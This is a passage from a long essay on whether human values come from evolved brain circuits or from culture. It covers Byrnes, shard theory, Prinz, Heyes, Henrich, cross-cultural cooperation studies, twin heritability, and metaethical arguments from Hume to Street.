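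Nobody has identified the circuit in a brain. Byrnes's best guess is that the signal indicating another person comes from one of the small cell groups in the medial preoptic area. The mouse experiment that linked care for pups to comforting stressed adults involved that area, which is mildly encouraging. But it didn't test whether any cells there respond to the mere thought of another mouse, which is the part of the theory that matters most here.

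Adam Marblestone, who has argued since 2016 that evolution gave the brain many specialised training signals, gives a sympathetic outside account in Asterisk. He considers the theory plausible but "far from validated in its details". He cites songbirds, which memorise an older bird's song and then practise it. Their dopamine cells fire according to how closely a note matches the tutor's song, but the brain suppresses these error signals when the birds sing to a potential mate. The reward therefore depends on a learned memory and on the social situation, roughly as Byrnes's theory requires. Marblestone also mentions fruit flies, which have about 20 kinds of dopamine cell sending signals to different compartments of a learning centre called the mushroom body. This fits the idea that brains train many predictors with many signals, but it doesn't show that brains have a circuit for compassion.

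### Cell types in the hypothalamus and brainstem

The best evidence for the broader division comes from surveys that sort brain cells by which genes are active in them. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) reviews recent surveys of the whole mouse brain, which found thousands of distinct groups of nerve cells. The greatest diversity was in deep regions, including the hypothalamus and brainstem, even though the cortex and cerebellum have far more cells. Different areas of cortex mostly repeat the same types, although neuroscientists had expected the cortex to contain the greatest variety, and one influential estimate was as many as 1,000 types.

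Chen and Macosko describe this with power laws. If a region has N nerve cells and T cell types, then

T = k × N^b,

where k is a constant and b determines how quickly variety increases with size. They report that b is below one in the learning regions and above one in the steering regions. To illustrate with invented values, if b were 0.2, a region with ten times as many cells would have about 1.6 times as many types. If b were 1.2, it would have about 16 times as many. Chen and Macosko infer that evolution enlarges learning regions by making more copies of a general-purpose unit, while it expands steering regions by adding specialised parts. This could help explain how the cortex of human ancestors grew to twice the size of a chimpanzee's in about six million years without a matching increase in genetic instructions.

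The surveys count cells but do not show what they do. Swallowing alone requires the brainstem to coordinate dozens of muscles with breathing and the contents of the mouth and stomach. A region that manages hundreds of such tasks would need many cell types even if it contributed nothing to human values. Chen and Macosko therefore also cite experiments in which stimulating specific cell groups in rodents produced thirst, itch, nausea or an apparent sense of social isolation. In rare human cases, stimulating the midbrain or hypothalamus produced despair, shame or extreme generosity. These results connect the steering regions to social feeling much more directly than the cell counts do.

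Chen and Macosko thank Byrnes for inspiring their two-part framework and helping with the writing, so their interpretation is not independent support for his. The cell surveys themselves are independent support, but they do little to favour Byrnes's view over Panksepp's, because the finding that the deep regions contain so much specialised machinery fits both equally well.

### What fits in 750 megabytes

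The size of the genome sets a separate limit. Human DNA has about 3 billion base pairs. Each can take one of four forms, which requires 2 bits, so the total is

3,000,000,000 × 2 bits = 6,000,000,000 bits = 750,000,000 bytes,

or about 750 megabytes. That has to cover the whole body, and much of it has no known role in building the brain.

A human brain has roughly 100 trillion connections between nerve cells. Recording one bit about each would take 12.5 terabytes, nearly 17,000 times the size of the genome, so the genome can't contain a list of an adult's brain connections. Byrnes thinks a person's learned model of the world probably amounts to several gigabytes, which wouldn't fit either. Every adult must therefore have acquired much detailed content after conception, including most of the content of their particular loves, loyalties and opinions.

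Innate values could still be numerous or complex within this limit. If specifying one innate drive took 10 kilobytes, a thousand drives would take 10 megabytes, or a little over 1% of the genome. Panksepp's seven systems would fit easily. Short instructions can also have complex effects. For example, a rule such as "favour those you grew up with" could shape a whole society.

The arithmetic also assumes that DNA works like a computer file. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Human Genome's Tangled Physicality May Confound AI* (2026) argues that the genome is neither a blueprint nor an algorithm. If so, 750 megabytes measures the length of the sequence, not how much of an adult brain a developing body can produce from it, and the figure can't show that inherited values are simple. The basic conclusion still holds, because no ancestor could have passed on a description of the woman's friend, however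 much storage was available.

### Shard theory

In *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), Alex Turner, then a postdoctoral researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, starts from a problem in AI. Suppose engineers want a machine to value trees. Before training, they don't know where in its network the concept of a tree will form, so they can't write a rule that detects the concept and rewards it. Turner argues that the same problem applies to genes. A person's concept of death probably forms in no predictable place, so genes can't directly wire it to fear. He draws the same conclusion about thoughts of family, cheating on a partner, seeking power or someone's higher status. Genes can use signals from the senses, which arrive along predictable paths, so Turner does not rule out an innate detector for cute faces.

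Turner doubts that genes could target concepts by relying on them to form in roughly the same place in everyone's brain. He argues that people blind from birth care about others too, even though their brains are organised very differently. In July 2022 he put the chance that genes can target several interesting kinds of thought at about 8%, and by the end of August he had lowered it to 3%.

A critic replied that the newer parts of the brain developed connected to older control circuits and learn partly by predicting them, so thoughts about danger are tied to bodily fear from the start. Imagining a threatening person with a weapon can make the body react. Turner agreed that he should have discussed this but asked for evidence that such ties give genes access to abstract concepts. Byrnes's predictors are a detailed proposal of this general kind. They find a concept by what it predicts, so its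 location in the brain doesn't matter. Turner's argument is therefore convincing against direct wiring, but genes could still have considerable influence through indirect access.

Turner and Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student in computer science, proposed that values are learned influences on decisions, which they called shards. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by CHAI, the Berkeley centre where Turner worked, gives the example of a person who sees a friend smile. The smile triggers a reward, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led up to it, such as the decision to meet the friend or tell a joke. After enough such rewards, the person has a friendship shard, which favours similar choices in similar situations. A shard may have little effect outside the settings that formed it, so someone could be devoted to friends at home and hardly think of them at work. When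 several shards are active at once, they compete, and the resulting decision need not serve any single overall goal.

Turner and Pope took much of their picture of the brain from Byrnes, but they consider the inherited reward circuits fairly crude and concentrate on what people learn from them, whereas Byrnes thinks the circuits are intricate and wants to describe each one. In 2022 Turner also doubted that genes could build a circuit that detects and rewards thoughts about other people, and asked why nearly everyone cares about others if genes can't do this. Byrnes's answer depends on almost exactly such a circuit, which works with the help of learning.

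Turner and Pope use "value" for anything that reliably pulls a person towards a choice, including a liking for fruit juice. Byrnes would call that liking a desire, meaning a learned idea that now seems good in itself because it was active just before a reward. Something can be a value or desire in these senses even if the person would not endorse it on reflection, so explaining shards or desires may not explain a person's considered values.

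Panksepp agreed that the newest part of the cortex starts out nearly blank, so his disagreement with the other three was mainly about what is innate beneath it. He held that inherited circuits produce feelings such as tenderness and grief, and that these feelings are already values. Byrnes thinks the inherited part is a set of signals that need not correspond to any familiar emotion. He expects dozens of innate drives and treats Panksepp's seven systems only as a useful starting point for guessing some of them. Byrnes also assigns the amygdala to the Learning Subsystem, whereas Panksepp made parts of it central to RAGE and FEAR.

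Still, Byrnes's theory has something in common with Panksepp's. A circuit that makes a friend's suffering unpleasant already favours some values over others, and Panksepp could reasonably call that an outline of human values. In shard theory, people inherit less than this. The theory would be in difficulty if they turned out to inherit much more, as some critics argue from evidence that people's values are partly heritable.

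### The same signal in different lives

Between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a gosling becomes attached to a prominent object nearby and follows it around. The object is nearly always its mother, but it can be another animal, a box or a pair of boots. Byrnes suggests that a crude innate detector trains a predictor during those few hours, after which the learning rate falls permanently to zero. Two goslings with identical innate circuits could therefore become attached to different things.

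People keep learning for much longer, and their signals leave more room for variation. Suppose two children have equally strong Approval Reward, but one grows up among relatives who admire a quick, cutting reply and the other among relatives who admire silence. Each may come to value what wins respect at home and, as an adult, find the other's manners offensive, even though a researcher who examined only their steering circuits would find no difference.

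The same reward signal can also lead people to want different things in different periods. Chen and Macosko mention innate drives for rich food and social approval, which now lead people to processed sugar and social media. Earlier humans presumably had much the same drives but could not have wanted either product.

Even the signals are only roughly universal. They change within a lifetime, for example at puberty, and Byrnes thinks some sociopaths lack several of the usual social drives. But nearly everyone probably shares many of the signals, and these restrict what people can come to want. On Byrnes's account, a desire fades if it stops predicting reward, so upbringing can't make people permanently want just anything.

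On this view, evolved reward signals ground the content of some values more firmly than others. Water relieves thirst wherever a child grows up, so children everywhere learn to want it. But what earns admiration depends on who is giving it, and children begin to learn the standards of the people around them long before they can question those standards.

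## The view that culture supplies the content of values

Children learn from the people around them what earns admiration, and this varies a great deal from place to place. Some philosophers and scientists conclude that culture, meaning whatever people learn from one another and pass on, supplies most of what people value. They think the traits people inherit biologically are too general to determine a society's rules.

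The philosopher Jesse Prinz, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes and the anthropologist Joseph Henrich have each developed a version of this view. They disagree about how much is inborn, and Henrich allows the most.

### Prinz's case against innate morality

In *Is Morality Innate?*, Prinz separates good behaviour from moral judgment. Bees die defending their colonies, but nobody credits them with a moral sense. For Prinz, someone holds a moral rule against stealing if they would feel guilty about stealing and would blame other people for it, even when the victim is a stranger. The rats that freed their cagemates may have behaved well, but no experiment has shown that they would feel guilty about leaving the door shut.

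Prinz calls a trait innate only if it develops through psychological mechanisms dedicated to it. The psychologist B. F. Skinner trained pigeons to play toy pianos, using their general ability to learn from rewards. In some flea circuses, the fleas seem to play catch because their trainer has coated the ball in a chemical that fleas instinctively push away. Both behaviors depend on inborn abilities, but neither behavior itself evolved. Prinz thinks people similarly build morality out of general learning and emotions that evolved for other purposes.

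A ban on harming others is the obvious candidate for an innate rule, and every society forbids some harm. But societies differ greatly over whom one may harm and why. Among the Ilongot of the Philippines, a boy did not become a man until he had taken the head of an innocent person from the next village, and the women cheered when he brought it home. A defender of innate morality could say that the rule is universal and only the exceptions vary. Prinz replies that if a culture can add any exceptions it likes, the rule has no content, because "don't whistle, except when whistling is acceptable" would be just as universal. This reply seems hasty, because people nearly everywhere expect a reason for killing a neighbour but not for whistling. The rule against harm therefore has some content, though perhaps not much.

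Prinz denies that even the incest taboo is innate, though inbreeding spreads harmful genes and most people avoid sex with close relatives. He accepts that the avoidance may be innate, but people also avoid rotten food without condemning anyone who eats it. In one large survey of cultures that Prinz cites, only 44% had a taboo on incest within the immediate family, perhaps because few people need a rule against something they don't want to do. There is little agreement about sex between more distant relatives. About a fifth of the world's married couples are cousins, which many Americans would find revolting.

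Henrich and other anthropologists used the ultimatum game to study fairness in 15 small-scale societies. In the game, one player receives some money and offers part of it to a second player. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. Western players offer about 45% on average. The Machiguenga of Peru offered 26% on average, and their most common offer was 15%. Prinz attributes the difference to how people make a living. Machiguenga families farm small temporary plots and rarely depend on anyone outside the family, whereas peoples who trade heavily or hunt very large animals together tend to split the money more equally. Most people everywhere seem to refuse an extremely low offer, so there may be a shared minimum, but ideas of a fair share differ widely between societies.

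Prinz still treats a good deal of human psychology as inborn, including ordinary emotions, such as distress at the suffering of others, and the capacity to have feelings about feelings, such as guilt about not being sad. He also includes the ability to take another person's point of view and some social tendencies, such as returning favours, that cultures can turn into rules. Panksepp or Byrnes would accept much of this.

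The disagreement is therefore partly about what to call moral. Rosas (2012), in *Morality and the pro-social emotions*, accepts Prinz's distinction between helpful dispositions and moral judgment but doubts that it counts against innate morality. Rex and Abrantes (2016), in *Moral Nativism*, find little evidence for an inborn moral grammar, yet think that people learn moral rules so easily that the brain must be prepared for them. For the grounding of content, what we call inherited dispositions matters less than how they affect learning. If distress at suffering makes a rule against cruelty easier to teach than a rule requiring it, inheritance has influenced what people value, whether or not the distress is itself moral.

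### How people come to have rules at all

Henrich starts from cumulative culture, in which each generation inherits skills and customs, adds small improvements and passes them on, until the result is better than anything one person could have invented. One of his examples is bitter cassava, a root that releases cyanide. Some Amazonian peoples scrape, grate, wash and boil it over several days. A cook who skipped some steps might notice nothing wrong, because the poison can take years to cause harm. Learners are therefore safer copying the whole procedure than trusting their own judgment about which steps matter.

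On Henrich's view, social rules accumulate in a similar way, and groups whose rules helped them cooperate tended to flourish. Living under rules then changed human genes, because people who quickly learned and obeyed the local rules did better than people who kept breaking them. Henrich thinks people inherit a psychology for learning rules, obeying them and punishing those who break them, along with tendencies to copy the majority and people of high standing. The rules they learn depend on where they grow up.

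Heyes (2024), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, argues that people also learn how to think about rules from one another. On this account, the genetic inheritance peculiar to humans is "Small Ordinary", meaning modest adjustments to abilities that other animals have. People pay more attention to faces and voices than other animals do, respond more strongly to social rewards, and learn and remember more. This "starter kit" helps them learn about everything, including rules. Heyes compares the ability to reason about rules to literacy, which is complex and important but too recent for evolution to have produced a mechanism for it.

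A Victorian child who stood whenever an adult entered the room might have learned to do so in stages. At first, standing brought smiles and attention. After many repetitions it became a habit, and then pleasant in itself. These stages required only the kind of learning found in many animals. Later the child began to understand that adults expected this behavior, and learned from their conversation the idea of a rule, along with the shame of breaking one.

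Heyes criticises the usual evidence for an inborn psychology of rules. All societies have rules, but they also face similar problems and could have reached similar solutions independently. Three-year-olds protest when a puppet plays a game wrongly, but by that age they have heard adults say "no" and "stop" thousands of times. In laboratory games, people will pay to punish a cheat who has not harmed them, but outside the laboratory they seldom do so when nobody is watching.

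People often confuse what is right with what is common, which is also evidence against a mechanism dedicated to rules about what is right. Researchers told children aged 4 to 13 that members of a group listened to a certain kind of music. The children disapproved of a member who listened to something else, and some said it was not allowed. Experience and teaching also affect moral development. In one comparison, children in China began at age three to favour people who had helped others, while children in Germany began at five. Scores on tests of moral reasoning rise steadily with years of schooling.

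This evidence doesn't rule out Henrich's view, since an inborn mechanism might use what most people do as a clue to what they require. Heyes offers the theory as a hypothesis and suggests testing it by rewarding children for doing the opposite of what an adult does, then showing them the puppet. If children learn by general methods, they should protest when the puppet copies the adult.

Several critics object that if the ability to handle rules was so useful for so long, natural selection would have made it innate. Heyes replies that this doesn't seem to have happened even with the fear of snakes. Snakes catch people's attention more readily than flowers do, but people learn to fear both in the same way. The reply is reasonable, but a slight inherited bias in attention may still be enough to make fear of snakes far more common than fear of flowers. An inherited bias towards faces or social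 approval could influence human values in the same way.

### Seven kinds of cooperation in 60 societies

Prinz thinks researchers have yet to find a moral rule that all societies share. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) propose seven. They regard morality as a collection of biological and cultural solutions to problems of cooperation, and use game theory, the mathematics of strategic choices, to identify the problems. For example, two people who want the same field can avoid a fight if they leave it to whoever had it first. They therefore predict that people everywhere will approve of respect for property. They make the same prediction about helping family, helping one's group, returning favours, bravery, deference to superiors and the fair division of disputed resources.

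To test this, they sampled 60 societies, chosen to represent the world's regions, from a large archive of anthropologists' reports. They gathered 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms from 603 sources. Two of the three authors read every paragraph and noted whether it presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. A third reader, who didn't know the hypothesis, then coded the 1,426 paragraphs that the first two had found relevant.

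The third reader agreed with them on 8,704 of 9,982 decisions, or 87%. That sounds impressive, but most paragraphs don't mention most of the behaviours, so readers will often agree by marking nothing. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p is the observed agreement and q is the agreement to expect by chance, then

κ = (p − q) / (1 − q).

The overall κ was 0.58, which implies that chance would have produced agreement of about 70%. The readers disagreed over whether a paragraph expressed approval, but no reader saw approval where another saw disapproval. They then resolved all their differences through discussion.

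| Behaviour | Societies with evidence of approval (of 60) | Approving paragraphs | κ before discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respecting property | 54 | 218 | 0.75 |
| Helping family | 47 | 214 | 0.52 |
| Helping one's group | 44 | 127 | 0.47 |
| Returning favours and injuries | 43 | 151 | 0.66 |
| Deferring to superiors | 35 | 133 | 0.56 |
| Bravery | 32 | 101 | 0.65 |
| Dividing disputed resources | 9 | 17 | 0.14 |

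In 961 of 962 cases, the paragraph presented the behaviour as good. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired a man for stealing openly because it showed that he was not afraid of anyone. Seven other paragraphs showed that the Chuuk approved of respect for property.

The absence of counterexamples is striking, but it doesn't mean that all 60 societies approve of all seven behaviours. Curry and colleagues found evidence for an average of 4.4 behaviours per society, and none for 156 of the 420 combinations of society and behaviour. They reasonably suspect that the records are incomplete, because they found more of the behaviours in societies with more paragraphs in the archive. They had evidence for fairness from only nine societies. The third reader had also counted general praise for sharing, which Curry and colleagues excluded because they often couldn't tell whom people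 were sharing with.

The coding rules also made approval easy to find, since a mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" counted as approval, even though the phrase may have been the anthropologist's. The categories are broad enough that reciprocity includes both revenge and forgiveness, so two societies could disagree completely about how to treat an enemy and still be counted as sharing the value.

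Hand-coding is slow, so in *Moral universals* Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) used a computer to search the archive's reports on 256 societies for words associated with each of the seven values. They again found most of the seven in most societies and in every region, with minor differences by region and by how people made a living. The results matched the earlier hand-coding closely enough that they considered the method valid. This makes it much less likely that the first result depended on an unusual choice of 60 societies. But the second study shares an archive, a theory and an author with the first, and counting words can't reliably distinguish what local people believe from what the anthropologist thinks of them.

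In three commentaries on the 60-society study, scholars question how much of morality is about cooperation. The psychologist Paul Bloom points out that people also moralise sex, and that their outrage at a man caught having sex with a pig is not about whether he cooperates well. Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban mention the prohibition on killing cows in India, which they think has led to human deaths. The philosopher David Wong thinks morality also offers people ideals of a worthwhile life, some of which have little to do with cooperation. Curry and colleagues accept that they may not be able to explain every moral rule. Their results could still hold, because people everywhere might consider cooperation good even if morality also includes other things.

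Even if all seven values are universal, it doesn't follow that they are innate. Nearly every society has clothing, weapons and marriage, and Prinz doubts that any of these is inborn. People everywhere get cold and can see that a covering helps. Similarly, people in every society have possessions to protect and children to raise, and a society that approved of stealing from neighbours and neglecting children would not last long. A shared problem and ordinary intelligence can therefore produce a shared rule without a gene for it. Curry and colleagues themselves attribute the seven values to a mixture of instinct and invention, and their survey can't show how much each contributed.

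### What twin studies measure

Psychologists also look for the influence of genes by asking why people within a society differ. Identical twins share practically all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average about half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins resemble each other more in their political views, genes are probably part of the reason. The simplest estimate of heritability, h², is

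h² = 2 × (r₁ − r₂),

where r₁ is the correlation between identical twins and r₂ the correlation between fraternal twins. For example, correlations of 0.6 and 0.4 would give a heritability of 0.4, or 40%. The method assumes that parents and others treat identical twins no more alike than fraternal ones in ways that affect the trait.

In *The heritability of human values* (2022), the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller uses this research to argue against shard theory, which holds that people learn their values from fairly crude inborn rewards. Miller reports that political values are about 40% heritable and that religious belief, sensitivity to injustice and vegetarianism are heritable to some degree. A review of twin research on 17,804 traits of all kinds found an average heritability of 49%. Growing up in the same family usually made little difference. Miller also argues that if genes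 only set up simple rewards before birth, their influence should fade as people gain experience, but the heritability of many traits rises with age.

Byrnes replied that the results of twin studies are just what one should expect if people inherit different reward functions. For example, a girl's inborn rewards might make her sympathetic to authoritarian politics, but as a sheltered child she may never hear an authoritarian argument. As an adult she meets more people and reads more, and eventually finds the ideas that appeal to her, so the influence of her genes grows. Byrnes admits that he doesn't know what sort of reward could have this effect. One of the two people who proposed shard theory also replied that he would have guessed a heritability of about 50% for values. He said that shard theory concerns how genes influence values and predicts no particular level of heritability.

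These replies largely succeed. Miller has good evidence that upbringing alone doesn't explain why adults in the same society disagree. But even when a person learns a value, genes may have made it easier to learn. A child who finds crowds thrilling may learn to value a different kind of life from one who finds them exhausting.

Nor does heritability show that a value is universal. It is a ratio,

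h² = V_G / (V_G + V_E),

where V_G is the variation in a population due to genetic differences and V_E is the variation due to everything else. If V_G is 4 and V_E is 6, heritability is 40%. If schools and families then become more alike, so that V_E falls to 2, it rises to 67%, although nobody's genes have changed. A trait that everyone shares can have a heritability close to zero. Genes direct the growth of fingers, and nearly everyone is born with ten, but adults with fewer have mostly lost them in accidents. The number of fingers is therefore universal and built by genes, yet hardly heritable in this sense.

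High heritability shows that genes contribute to disagreement. If some people are born more inclined to obey authority and others to resist it, evolution has not given humanity a common view of authority. Most twin studies also compare people within one country, so they reveal little about differences between countries. The same inborn inclination to religious devotion could help produce a Catholic nun in Spain and a Buddhist nun in Thailand.

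### Damage to the prefrontal cortex

If morality were innate, one might expect some part of the brain to contain it, and the usual candidate is the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead. In 1999 Steven Anderson, Antonio Damasio and their colleagues described two adults who had suffered damage there before they were 16 months old, one when a vehicle ran her over and the other during surgery for a tumour. Both grew up in stable homes and had normal intelligence. Yet they lied and stole, showed little remorse, and did not improve when punished. They also reasoned about moral dilemmas much as young children do. People who suffer the same kind of damage in adulthood may also behave badly, but they can usually still explain the rules.

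This evidence comes from only two patients, and their injuries were not identical. But people who injure the prefrontal cortex as adults still know moral rules, which suggests that the region does not store them. It seems more likely to help a child learn the rules, perhaps by connecting what the child does with how the child feels when others are hurt or angry. Other regions can apparently retain the rules once an adult knows them.

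Prinz makes a similar argument about psychopaths, who often treat moral rules as mere conventions. They also learn fear slowly, tolerate more pain than other people, and have trouble recognising sadness in faces. Children who feel little when others scold them or cry would struggle to learn right from wrong even if no part of the brain were devoted to morality. Prinz also discusses a man who, after a brain injury, could no longer work out who was cheating in a social exchange but could still reason about safety precautions. The injury was large and also impaired his ability to recognise social blunders and understand words for mental states.

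When damage to a brain region takes away an ability, it does not follow that the region contained that ability. For example, a small injury towards the back of the left hemisphere can leave an adult unable to read, but writing is only about 5,000 years old, and no region of the brain evolved to contain the alphabet. Readers of Arabic and readers of English use much the same region to recognise the different scripts they have learned.

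The cases of early injury are nonetheless hard to reconcile with the view that culture alone can instil values. Both patients had attentive parents and heard the same rules as other children, but the teaching largely failed without a particular inherited part of the brain.

### Mourning the dead

A woman whose husband has died may search for him in crowds or listen for his key in the door. Panksepp's PANIC/GRIEF system, which responds to separation, would explain the searching and why a death in the family hurts so much. But it can't explain why people hold funerals, because separation distress moves an animal to find whoever is missing, and a funeral is for someone who will not come back.

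People have to understand death before they can mourn. In the discussion under *The heritability of human values*, Byrnes observes that small children have no concept of death and that cultures may understand it differently. Once a widow has learned what death means, Byrnes's predictors could trigger her distress when she merely thinks of her husband's empty chair.

In Prinz's account, blame also helps form rules. A child who giggles at a funeral sees the adults' angry faces and feels ashamed. Next time, the child keeps quiet and is shocked if a cousin giggles. Because people have feelings about their feelings, the child may grow up to feel guilty about not being sad enough when an uncle dies, and by then the rule applies whether or not anyone feels grief.

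Heyes's theory would explain why people come to see the local way of treating a dead body as the only decent one, since they easily mistake what is common for what is right. Herodotus tells of a Persian king who asked some Greeks how much he would have to pay them to eat their dead fathers, and they said no sum would be enough. He then asked some Indians, who ate their dead fathers, how much they would take to burn them, and they cried out in horror. Whether or not the story is accurate, both groups in it care about their fathers and want to honour them, and each is outraged by how the other does so.

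Bloom doubts that people in any culture are entirely indifferent to what happens to the corpse of someone they loved, and cites this concern as an example of morality that isn't about cooperation. Curry and colleagues reply that corpses spread disease, so disposing of them is a matter of public health. That may explain why every society has to do something with its dead, but not why a family would visit a grave for 40 years.

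Wong discusses Confucian rites, which express respect for others and which people also admire for the grace of the performance. In the *Analects*, a collection of the sayings of Confucius and his followers, a student argues that one year of mourning for a parent is enough and that three will cause music and other customs to decay. Confucius answers that a child spends its first three years in its parents' arms. He is appealing to parental care, a value as mammalian as any. But no fact about mammals makes three years right and one year wrong, and the student disagreed with Confucius despite knowing as much about parents as he did.

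Panksepp's theory therefore best explains the pain of mourning, Prinz's the duty to mourn, and Heyes's the attachment to one form of mourning. Nobody has traced an actual rite through all these steps, and mourning may also arise in other ways. For example, people mourn kings they never met, and their distress can hardly come from losing a companion.

### What a shared base could fix

A shared biological base could plausibly make certain broad concerns nearly universal. Almost everywhere, people care about their children, companions, safety and social standing. They dislike being hurt or cheated, and the deaths of people close to them matter. A society that tried to make its members indifferent to all of this would probably fail, however thoroughly it trained them. To that extent, biology influences what people value as well as making culture possible.

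Values this broad don't determine which should come first when they conflict. In Sophocles' play, Antigone buries her brother although the king has forbidden it, and dies for it. The play is about whether family loyalty or deference to superiors should prevail, and both are among the seven values. Confucius thought a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, while the later Confucian Xunzi thought a son should follow what is right even against his father. Curry and colleagues could not measure how societies ranked the seven values, but they had the impression that the ranking varied. Some societies seemed to put family before the group, and others the reverse.

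Societies can also share a value but differ on its scope. Nearly all of the 60 societies approved of respect for property, but they differed over whether women or children could own anything and whether one person could own another. Similarly, everyone may agree that people should return favours but disagree about whether a grateful client's gift to an official is a favour or a bribe.

The largest gap concerns whose interests count. According to an anthropologist whom Prinz cites, the Gahuku Gama of New Guinea did not consider it immoral to harm someone outside their own social group. In the 60-society study, respect for property similarly requires only that people not steal "from your group at least". When a neighbour hides a runaway slave, the owner can appeal to respect for property, but the neighbour can appeal to the duty to help group members only if the runaway is one.

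## Whether an evolved origin gives a value authority

Suppose a river floods, and a woman carries her son to high ground before going back for other people's children. The next day a family from a village downstream asks for shelter, and her neighbours want to drive them away. Natural selection probably helped produce both reactions. Parents who protected their children left more descendants, and people who kept their help for their own group gave it mostly to relatives and others likely to return it. Yet most of us would approve of the mother and condemn her neighbours.

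An evolved origin isn't enough to justify what the neighbours want to do, just as it isn't enough to justify male mice attacking pups. It isn't enough to discredit a disposition either, or it would discredit the mother's care. Philosophers have defended more careful versions of both ideas, and we should be able to use any of them to judge the case of this village.

### What follows from the facts

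In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume complained that writers on morality go from describing how things are to saying how they ought to be, without explaining the change. Philosophers now usually treat this as a point about logic. "Humans evolved to care for their children" does not by itself imply that parents ought to care for their children. The argument needs another premise, such as "people ought to do what they evolved to do". But if humans also evolved to be hostile to strangers, that premise implies that they ought to be hostile to strangers.

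Hume's gap applies only when someone infers what people ought to do from facts alone. Once we accept a value, facts can help us decide how to act on it. Someone who thinks parents ought to keep babies safe, and who learns that babies lose heat quickly, can conclude that parents ought to keep them warm. Hume also connected morality with human nature, since he traced it to feelings such as sympathy.

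G. E. Moore argued in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that "good" cannot be defined as any natural property, because we can always sensibly ask whether something with that property is good. For example, even if we agree that natural selection favoured hostility to strangers, we can still ask whether such hostility is good. If "good" simply meant "favoured by natural selection", this question would be as pointless as asking whether a bachelor is unmarried.

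This blocks attempts to settle the matter by definition. It doesn't rule out that goodness is some natural property, because people could also sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, and it was. But anyone who identifies goodness with a natural property has to justify that choice, and having evolved is a poor candidate because people can still ask whether to act on a trait or resist it, however they came to have it.

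The Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer thought that more evolved conduct was better conduct. He believed that evolution led towards richer and more peaceful forms of life, with harmonious human societies at the top. Darwin's theory includes no such direction. Spencer's conclusion depended on his admiration for peaceful societies, which he had built into his idea of evolution.

### Attachment, flourishing and cooperation

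Other philosophers try to find moral standards in human nature without treating everything that evolved as good. Patricia Churchland, in *Braintrust* (2011), traces morality to attachment. On her account, mammals evolved to extend the concern they have for their own safety to their young, and some species extended it further to mates, relatives and friends. People who care about one another then have to work out how to live together, including how to share food and settle quarrels, and some solutions work better than others. Churchland doesn't consider Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" a serious obstacle, because people rarely reach practical conclusions by strict deduction. A doctor, for example, can give good advice by weighing symptoms, risks and side effects, even though the advice can't be deduced from those facts.

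This seems right about how people reason. But the doctor's advice is good because it serves the patient's health, and a solution to a social problem is also good or bad for somebody. The villagers could say that they too have solved a problem, because their own children will have more food. Churchland could reply that feuds are harmful and that people often learn to trust strangers through trade and shared institutions. In many cases that would give the villagers a reason to change their minds, but if the family is weak and will never come back, driving them off may do the village no harm. We then have to decide whether the family's problem counts as well as the village's.

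In *Natural Goodness* (2001), Philippa Foot compared vices to defects in living things. She argued that we judge people's characters much as we judge the parts and behaviour of plants and animals, by the standard of how the species lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Biology and Appeals to Natural Teleology in Ethics* gives the example of a leaking heart valve, which is defective because of what valves do in the life of an animal. Similarly, a parent who felt nothing for their baby would have a defective will, because human babies cannot survive without care.

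William FitzPatrick, who wrote the entry, objects that we can't identify a trait's function without looking at its evolutionary history. Hearts pump blood and also make a noise. Pumping is their function because hearts that pumped helped our ancestors reproduce, while the noise was a side effect. By this test, all of an organism's functions ultimately contribute to passing on its genes, which may or may not be good for the organism, so the villagers' hostility could be functioning properly.

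Parisa Moosavi, one of Foot's defenders, bases biological functions on how an organism is organised rather than on its evolutionary history, and this does connect them with flourishing. But Moosavi accepts that we cannot derive a detailed account of human flourishing from biology. Foot could say that people who turn away a desperate family are not flourishing as human beings should. Her idea of flourishing would then include justice towards strangers, and we would need a reason from outside biology for including it.

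Oliver Scott Curry, who led the study of 60 societies, argues that the objections known as the "naturalistic fallacy", including Hume's and Moore's, do not count against his view of morality as cooperation. On this view, the mother is right because helping one's family is a form of cooperation. But her neighbours are also cooperating with one another, perhaps bravely. Curry could say that an agreement between the two villages would be better still because more people would gain from it, but this works only if both sides have something to offer. If the family has nothing left to offer, there may be no bargain to make, yet many people would think this is when the villagers most ought to take them in.

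Churchland, Foot and Curry all explain well why people care so much about children, but they have more trouble condemning the villagers, because they need a further premise about whose needs, flourishing or gains count. Some philosophers think such a premise could be true regardless of what anyone thinks. Sharon Street argues that the theory of evolution makes this very hard to believe.

### Street's Darwinian dilemma

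Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues against realism about value, the view that at least some truths about value do not depend on anyone's evaluative attitudes. By these she means desires, approval and disapproval, and judgements about what people have reason to do. A realist thinks that slavery would be wrong even if everyone approved of it and would still approve after careful thought. Street's argument is roughly as follows.

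1. Natural selection has greatly influenced the content of people's evaluative judgements.
2. If realism is true, that influence either had some relation to the independent truths about value or had none.
3. If it had none, most of our evaluative judgements are probably mistaken, which is hard to believe.
4. If it had some relation, natural selection must have favoured our ancestors for perceiving these truths, which is a poor scientific explanation.
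5. We should therefore reject realism.

As evidence for the first premise, Street points to judgements that are common almost everywhere, such as that people have greater obligations to their own children than to strangers and that they should return favours. People could have believed the opposite, but a creature that regarded kinship as a reason to harm someone would have attacked its own young and left few descendants. In her view, natural selection didn't give people complete moral judgements but shaped simpler tendencies, like a bird's urge to feed its chicks, and these tendencies influenced what people came to believe once they had language and could reflect. If humans had evolved to live more like bees, they might value an individual's survival only when it helped the community. She admits that the details of this history are speculative.

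On the first option, natural selection pushed people's values in directions that had nothing to do with the truth. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides set the boat's course, so that it would reach Bermuda only by luck.

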